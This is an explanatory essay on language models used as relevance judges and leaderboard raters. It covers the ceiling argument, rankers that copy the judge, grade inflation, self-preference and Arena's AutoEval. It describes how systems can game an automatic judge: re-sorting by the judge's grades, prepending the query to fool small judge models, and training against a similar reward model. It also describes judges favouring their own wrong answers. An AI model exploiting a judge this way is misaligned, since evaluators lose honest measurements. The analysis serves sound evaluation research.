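Sometimes the model's grade was more defensible than the human assessor's. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA graded it irrelevant, and the researchers agreed with the model.

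### Soboroff's ceiling

In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) objects on principle to using language models as assessors. Soboroff works at NIST and also co-authored the UMBRELA study, so the two camps overlap. A search engine predicts which documents are relevant, and so does whoever judges them. The evaluation treats the judge's predictions as the truth, so no ranking can score higher than one that reproduces them. If a system finds a good document that the judge failed to recognise, the system loses points.

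Soboroff concludes that a model's labels can't be used to measure performance above that model's own level, so a better model released next year would look worse than the old one. If we trusted a model to recognise relevant documents, we would use it as the search engine.

Human labels also impose a ceiling, as Soboroff accepts, but that ceiling is human judgment, which search engines are meant to match. A judge can still rank two systems correctly when both are better than it is, provided its mistakes are random. Suppose a judge labels 80% of documents correctly and makes its mistakes at random, while system A is correct on 95% of documents and system B on 85%. A agrees with the judge on 77% of documents (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20) and B on 71%. Both scores are too low, but A still ranks above B.

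If the judge instead makes every mistake that B makes, B agrees with the judge on 95% of documents and easily beats A. A ceiling does little harm to comparisons when the judge and the systems make unrelated mistakes, but a lot when one system shares the judge's mistakes, which is likely if both use the same language model.

Soboroff allows model labels when the judging model has information that the systems being evaluated lack, for instance because it has learned from human judgments on the same topics. Models might also check for mistakes by human assessors, or produce rough labels for training.

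### A ranker that copies the judge

In the extreme case, the system and the judge are the same model. The judge grades every document. NDCG treats the list sorted by those grades as ideal. If a ranker sorts its documents by the same grades, it produces the ideal list and scores 1.00, whatever people think of it. Here is an example for the rice query:

| Page | People's grade | Judge's grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
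| Food-safety agency | 3 | 2 |
| University | 2 | 0 |
| Recipe blog | 1 | 3 |
| Forum thread | 0 | 1 |

The ranker that copies the judge returns the blog first, then the agency, the forum and the university. With linear gain, its NDCG is 1.00 by the judge's grades and 0.79 by people's. A ranker that sorts the pages as people would scores 0.83 by the judge's grades and 1.00 by people's. An evaluator who used only the judge would pick the first ranker, even though it scores lower by people's grades.

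In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) describe a run that a University of Waterloo team entered in the TREC 2024 track to exploit the automatic evaluation. The team gathered the top passages from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade and compare them. The run ranked fifth by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the human assessors' grades.

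Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar, by re-sorting all the submitted runs with UMBRELA's grades. Twelve systems now had an NDCG above 0.95 according to UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 according to people. (They fell short of 1.00 because a system can only sort the passages it has found.) Agreement between the two rankings dropped:

| Systems compared | Tau for the original runs | Tau after re-sorting |
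| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Re-sorting also improved the runs by the assessors' standards. In a second entry, the Waterloo team sorted a baseline run with a model judge, which raised it from ninth to fourth place under manual assessment. Developers therefore have an honest reason to build the judge into their systems, but each one that does so makes the judge less useful for measuring those systems.

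Faggioli and colleagues had suggested two safeguards. The judge might be too expensive to use for ranking, or it might have information the ranker lacks. The first is weak because a developer can run the expensive model on just the top few documents. The second requires the evaluator to keep something secret, such as human judgments on the test topics.

### High agreement overall, low agreement at the top

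The table also shows low agreement among the top 20 original runs, before any re-sorting. The overall tau can still be as high as 0.89 because most pairs of systems in a large evaluation are easy to order. The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, and a tau of 0.89 means that the two rankings order roughly 153 of them differently. The top 20 systems form only 190 pairs, but with a tau of 0.51, about 47 of those are ordered differently. So 7% of the pairs produce about 30% of the disagreements, and these are the pairs that matter to anyone claiming a new best system.

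Part of this is noise in the human ranking, because assessors working alone judged only 27 topics, which makes good systems hard to separate. A second group of assessors might also have reordered the top 20. The low figure is a good reason not to use UMBRELA to choose the best system, but it doesn't prove that UMBRELA is worse at ranking the top systems than another person.

### Model judges and model-based rankers

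In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) looked for bias using rankings whose quality they controlled. They took the 2019 and 2020 collections from TREC's deep learning track and reordered the top 100 results from BM25, a standard keyword ranker. Language models produced some of the reorderings. Others, called oracles, used the assessors' own labels to sort the results, either perfectly or with a few good and bad results deliberately swapped. The table gives some NDCG scores for the top ten results in 2019.

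| Ranking | Scored by assessors' labels | Scored by Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with the third-best and third-worst swapped | 0.824 | 0.827 |
| Oracle with the best and worst swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash as ranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, a trained model-based ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |

All three oracles beat both model-based rankers under the assessors' labels, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels put both rankers ahead of all three oracles. One of those rankers was RankT5, so the effect isn't limited to rankers from Gemini's own family.

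Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards model-based rankers. The size of the bias is less certain than that suggests, because the oracles also have an unfair advantage. They rank documents by the same labels that are then used to score those rankings, just as UMBRELA's imitators do. Parry and colleagues' experiment with new assessors suggests that a second group of people would also have given the perfect oracle a lower score. A fairer test would build the oracles from one group's labels and compare the model judge with another group.

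The judges were also poor at telling similar systems apart. In the table, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks the oracle with the worse swap higher. The differences between the six oracles were all statistically significant by the assessors' labels, but the judge's ranking of them had a tau of only 0.60 with the assessors' ranking in 2019 (0.87 in 2020). The judge's labels also showed a significant difference between two model-based rankers where people's labels showed none.

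In a further experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade the rewritten versions higher, and if anything gave them slightly more low grades. In this test, the judge favoured the documents the rankers chose but not text written by a related model.

### Inflated grades

UMBRELA was more lenient than the human assessors. On the topics that both judged independently, it found 108 irrelevant passages per topic, compared with the assessors' 172. GPT-4.1 was similarly lenient when it checked answers for nuggets. But the GPT-4 version that Thomas and colleagues tested on TREC documents was stricter than the human assessors.

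In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured score inflation in four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on the 2019 and 2020 collections. On a four-grade scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. When the only choices were relevant or not relevant, they overrated 19% to 45%. The models were almost as confident when wrong as when right, so an evaluator can't find the errors by looking for low confidence.

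The researchers also added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and models had graded irrelevant. When the sentence was just the query, such as "do goldfish grow", one model gave most of the passages the top grade. When the sentence answered the query without using any of the query's words, most models gave only a middling grade. Repeating the query resembles what spammers did in the 1990s, when they filled pages with popular search terms. Two of the four models were fairly resistant, and larger current ones may be more so.

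Generous grading may leave the order of systems unchanged, but it shrinks the gaps between their scores. Suppose one system returns eight relevant documents in its top ten and another returns five. A judge that accepts every relevant document and 60% of the irrelevant ones will count, on average, 9.2 for the first system and 8 for the second. The gap falls from 3 to 1.2, and a small real improvement can become impossible to distinguish from noise.

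### Safeguards

Researchers with differing views on model judges, including Clarke and Bing's Craswell, jointly listed risks and remedies in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025). They accept model judgments in a research paper if its authors have recently checked them against those of real users and can show that the judge did not influence the system under test.

One remedy for circularity is to reserve one family of models for judging. Alternatively, several judges can vote, excluding any related to the system being judged. Evaluators can also keep the judge and its prompt secret and change them from time to time. None of these measures fully solves the problem, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

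Dietz and colleagues also want evaluators to compare individual labels, not only rankings of systems. They cite a study of conversational systems in which the rankings matched perfectly while the correlation between individual ratings was as low as 0.12. They want people to make new judgments every year and include the newest systems, because a judge that ranked last year's systems correctly may fail on ones that work differently.

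People who check a model's labels are another weak point, since they tend to agree with them. In the UMBRELA study, per-topic agreement was highest when assessors could see the model's grades. The grades may have helped them, or they may have stopped thinking for themselves. Dietz and colleagues suggest adding some deliberately wrong labels and rewarding the assessors who catch them.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

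In chat evaluation, a model judge may have written one of the answers it is judging. Arena reported in September 2026 that model judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people preferred those same answers. People can also choose wrongly, so comparing the judges with human votes can't show how much of that preference is undeserved.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by using tasks with known answers: mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others, with each pair presented in both orders. The researchers concentrated on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

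Strong models preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem in these cases, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics problems and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions.

The two mathematics figures are consistent because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 cases out of 100, and it always picks it in those cases. It also picks its own answer in 86% of the other four cases, or about 3.4 of them. It therefore picks its own answer about 99.4 times, and 97% of those choices are correct.

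With the same self-preference, a judge compared with an equally good rival would award itself 93% of the wins. Each model would be right in half of the cases, and the judge would choose itself in all the cases where it was right and in 86% of those where its rival was. Self-preference therefore distorts results least when one model is much better than the other, and most at the top of a leaderboard, where models are often close in quality.

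A judge model that gets a problem wrong will tend to pick any answer that matches its own, whichever model wrote it, so a preference for its own wrong answers need not come from favoring itself. Chen and colleagues found that writing out long reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful kind of self-preference, which would make sense if many of these cases are mistakes that the judge can correct by working through the problem again. The two kinds of self-preference can be measured when the correct answer is known, but most chat prompts have no single correct answer. If a judge prefers its own cover letter to another model's, for example, there is no answer key to check that choice against.

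### Arena's AutoEval

AutoEval, Arena's temporary automatic rating for new models, uses a reward model, which writes no answers and so has none of its own to prefer. Arena trained it on millions of votes to give each answer a single score. It predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To rate a new model, AutoEval follows four steps:

1. It samples prompts and answers from recent battles.
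2. It has the new model answer the same prompts, replacing one of the two original answers.
3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability of winning, which counts as that fraction of a win.
4. It adds these artificial votes to the human votes on other models and calculates a score in the usual way.

This takes less than an hour.

Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained only on earlier votes. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time when the human scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart. When the scores were less than 5 points apart, the human votes couldn't separate the models either.

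The accuracy figures are more useful than the correlation, which depends mostly on how widely the models' scores vary. Suppose the true scores of a large group of models have a standard deviation of 100 points, and an automatic score is typically off by 20. The correlation between automatic and true scores is then 100/√(100² + 20²), or 0.98. Among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 10, the same errors give a correlation of 10/√(10² + 20²), or 0.45.

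AutoEval's errors are probably well under 20 points, since it made no mistakes when the gap was more than 15. But in November 2026, the top 15 models on the text leaderboard were all within 34 points of one another. A developer could use AutoEval to check that a new model belongs in that group, but not to rank it reliably within the group.

AutoEval also copies the voters' faults, such as a liking for confident answers that are wrong.

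### Training against a similar reward model

Many chat developers already train against their own reward models, some of them with votes from Arena. The more a developer's reward model resembles Arena's, the more this training is like using a ranker that sorts documents by the judge's grades.

The effect resembles private testing, where the best variant comes out on top partly by luck. The variant with the highest automatic score probably has some real appeal, but part of its lead comes from the reward model's mistakes.

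More artificial votes would not remove this error, as more votes do when the error comes from having too few, because the reward model would repeat its mistakes. Only people's votes can correct the score, so it matters that Arena replaces automatic scores. If Arena's reward model and the developer's make the same mistakes, testing the variant on both wouldn't reveal the problem.

Training is also a far more thorough search than choosing among a few dozen variants. A chat model can learn to write whatever the reward model overrates, including kinds of text that were rare in the votes used to train the reward model. The correlation of 0.98 comes from models released soon after April 2026, before anyone could have trained against AutoEval's public scores. Clarke and Dietz predict that model judges will agree less with people as developers build the judges into their systems, so Arena should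 repeat the test regularly and publish the results.

### Dividing the work between models and people

The evidence from Bing and TREC supports using model judges to compare systems that clearly differ in quality and don't contain the judge. Model judges are cheap and fast here, and about as good as many human labellers. The critics are right to object to them when systems are close in quality, or when a system uses the judge or a closely related model. Given the critics' evidence, evaluators need people to make the final comparisons, but they can still use model judges.

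A model can discard the obviously irrelevant documents before human assessors read the rest. In the UMBRELA study, this reduced the assessors' reading by about 40%. But nobody sees the relevant documents that the model wrongly discards. With its best prompt type, GPT-4 missed about 21% of the relevant documents in Thomas and colleagues' sample and accepted about 10% of the irrelevant ones. At those rates, if 100 documents in a pool of 1,000 were relevant, assessors would read only 169 documents but miss 21 of the relevant ones.

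More than 97% of the discarded documents really are irrelevant, so someone glancing through them would not notice a problem. Assessors should also read a random sample of them, so that the evaluator can estimate how many relevant documents were discarded and whether some systems lose more of these than others.

Human judgments on a random sample of queries can also correct the model's scores. Suppose the judge gives system A an average of 0.96 over 1,000 queries and system B 0.90. On a random 100 of those queries, people's scores average 0.26 lower than the judge's for A and 0.15 lower for B. Subtracting these differences gives 0.70 for A and 0.75 for B, which reverses the order. The evaluator must calculate the correction separately for each system, because a system built around the judge gains more from the judge's mistakes. If the difference between the judge's and people's scores has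 a standard deviation of about 0.2 across queries, the corrected gap of 0.05 has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so the evaluator would want more human judgments before naming a winner.

Companies can also use automatic tests to reject bad ideas early. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* describes how the design company Canva checks changes to its search engine on artificial queries and documents with known answers, then tries those that pass on real users with interleaving and A/B tests. Arena suggests using AutoEval similarly, to narrow a large set of candidate models to a shortlist before people vote. Developers should also send voters a few randomly chosen rejects. Otherwise, nobody will vote on models that people would like but the reward model scores too low, and the developers won't discover the error.
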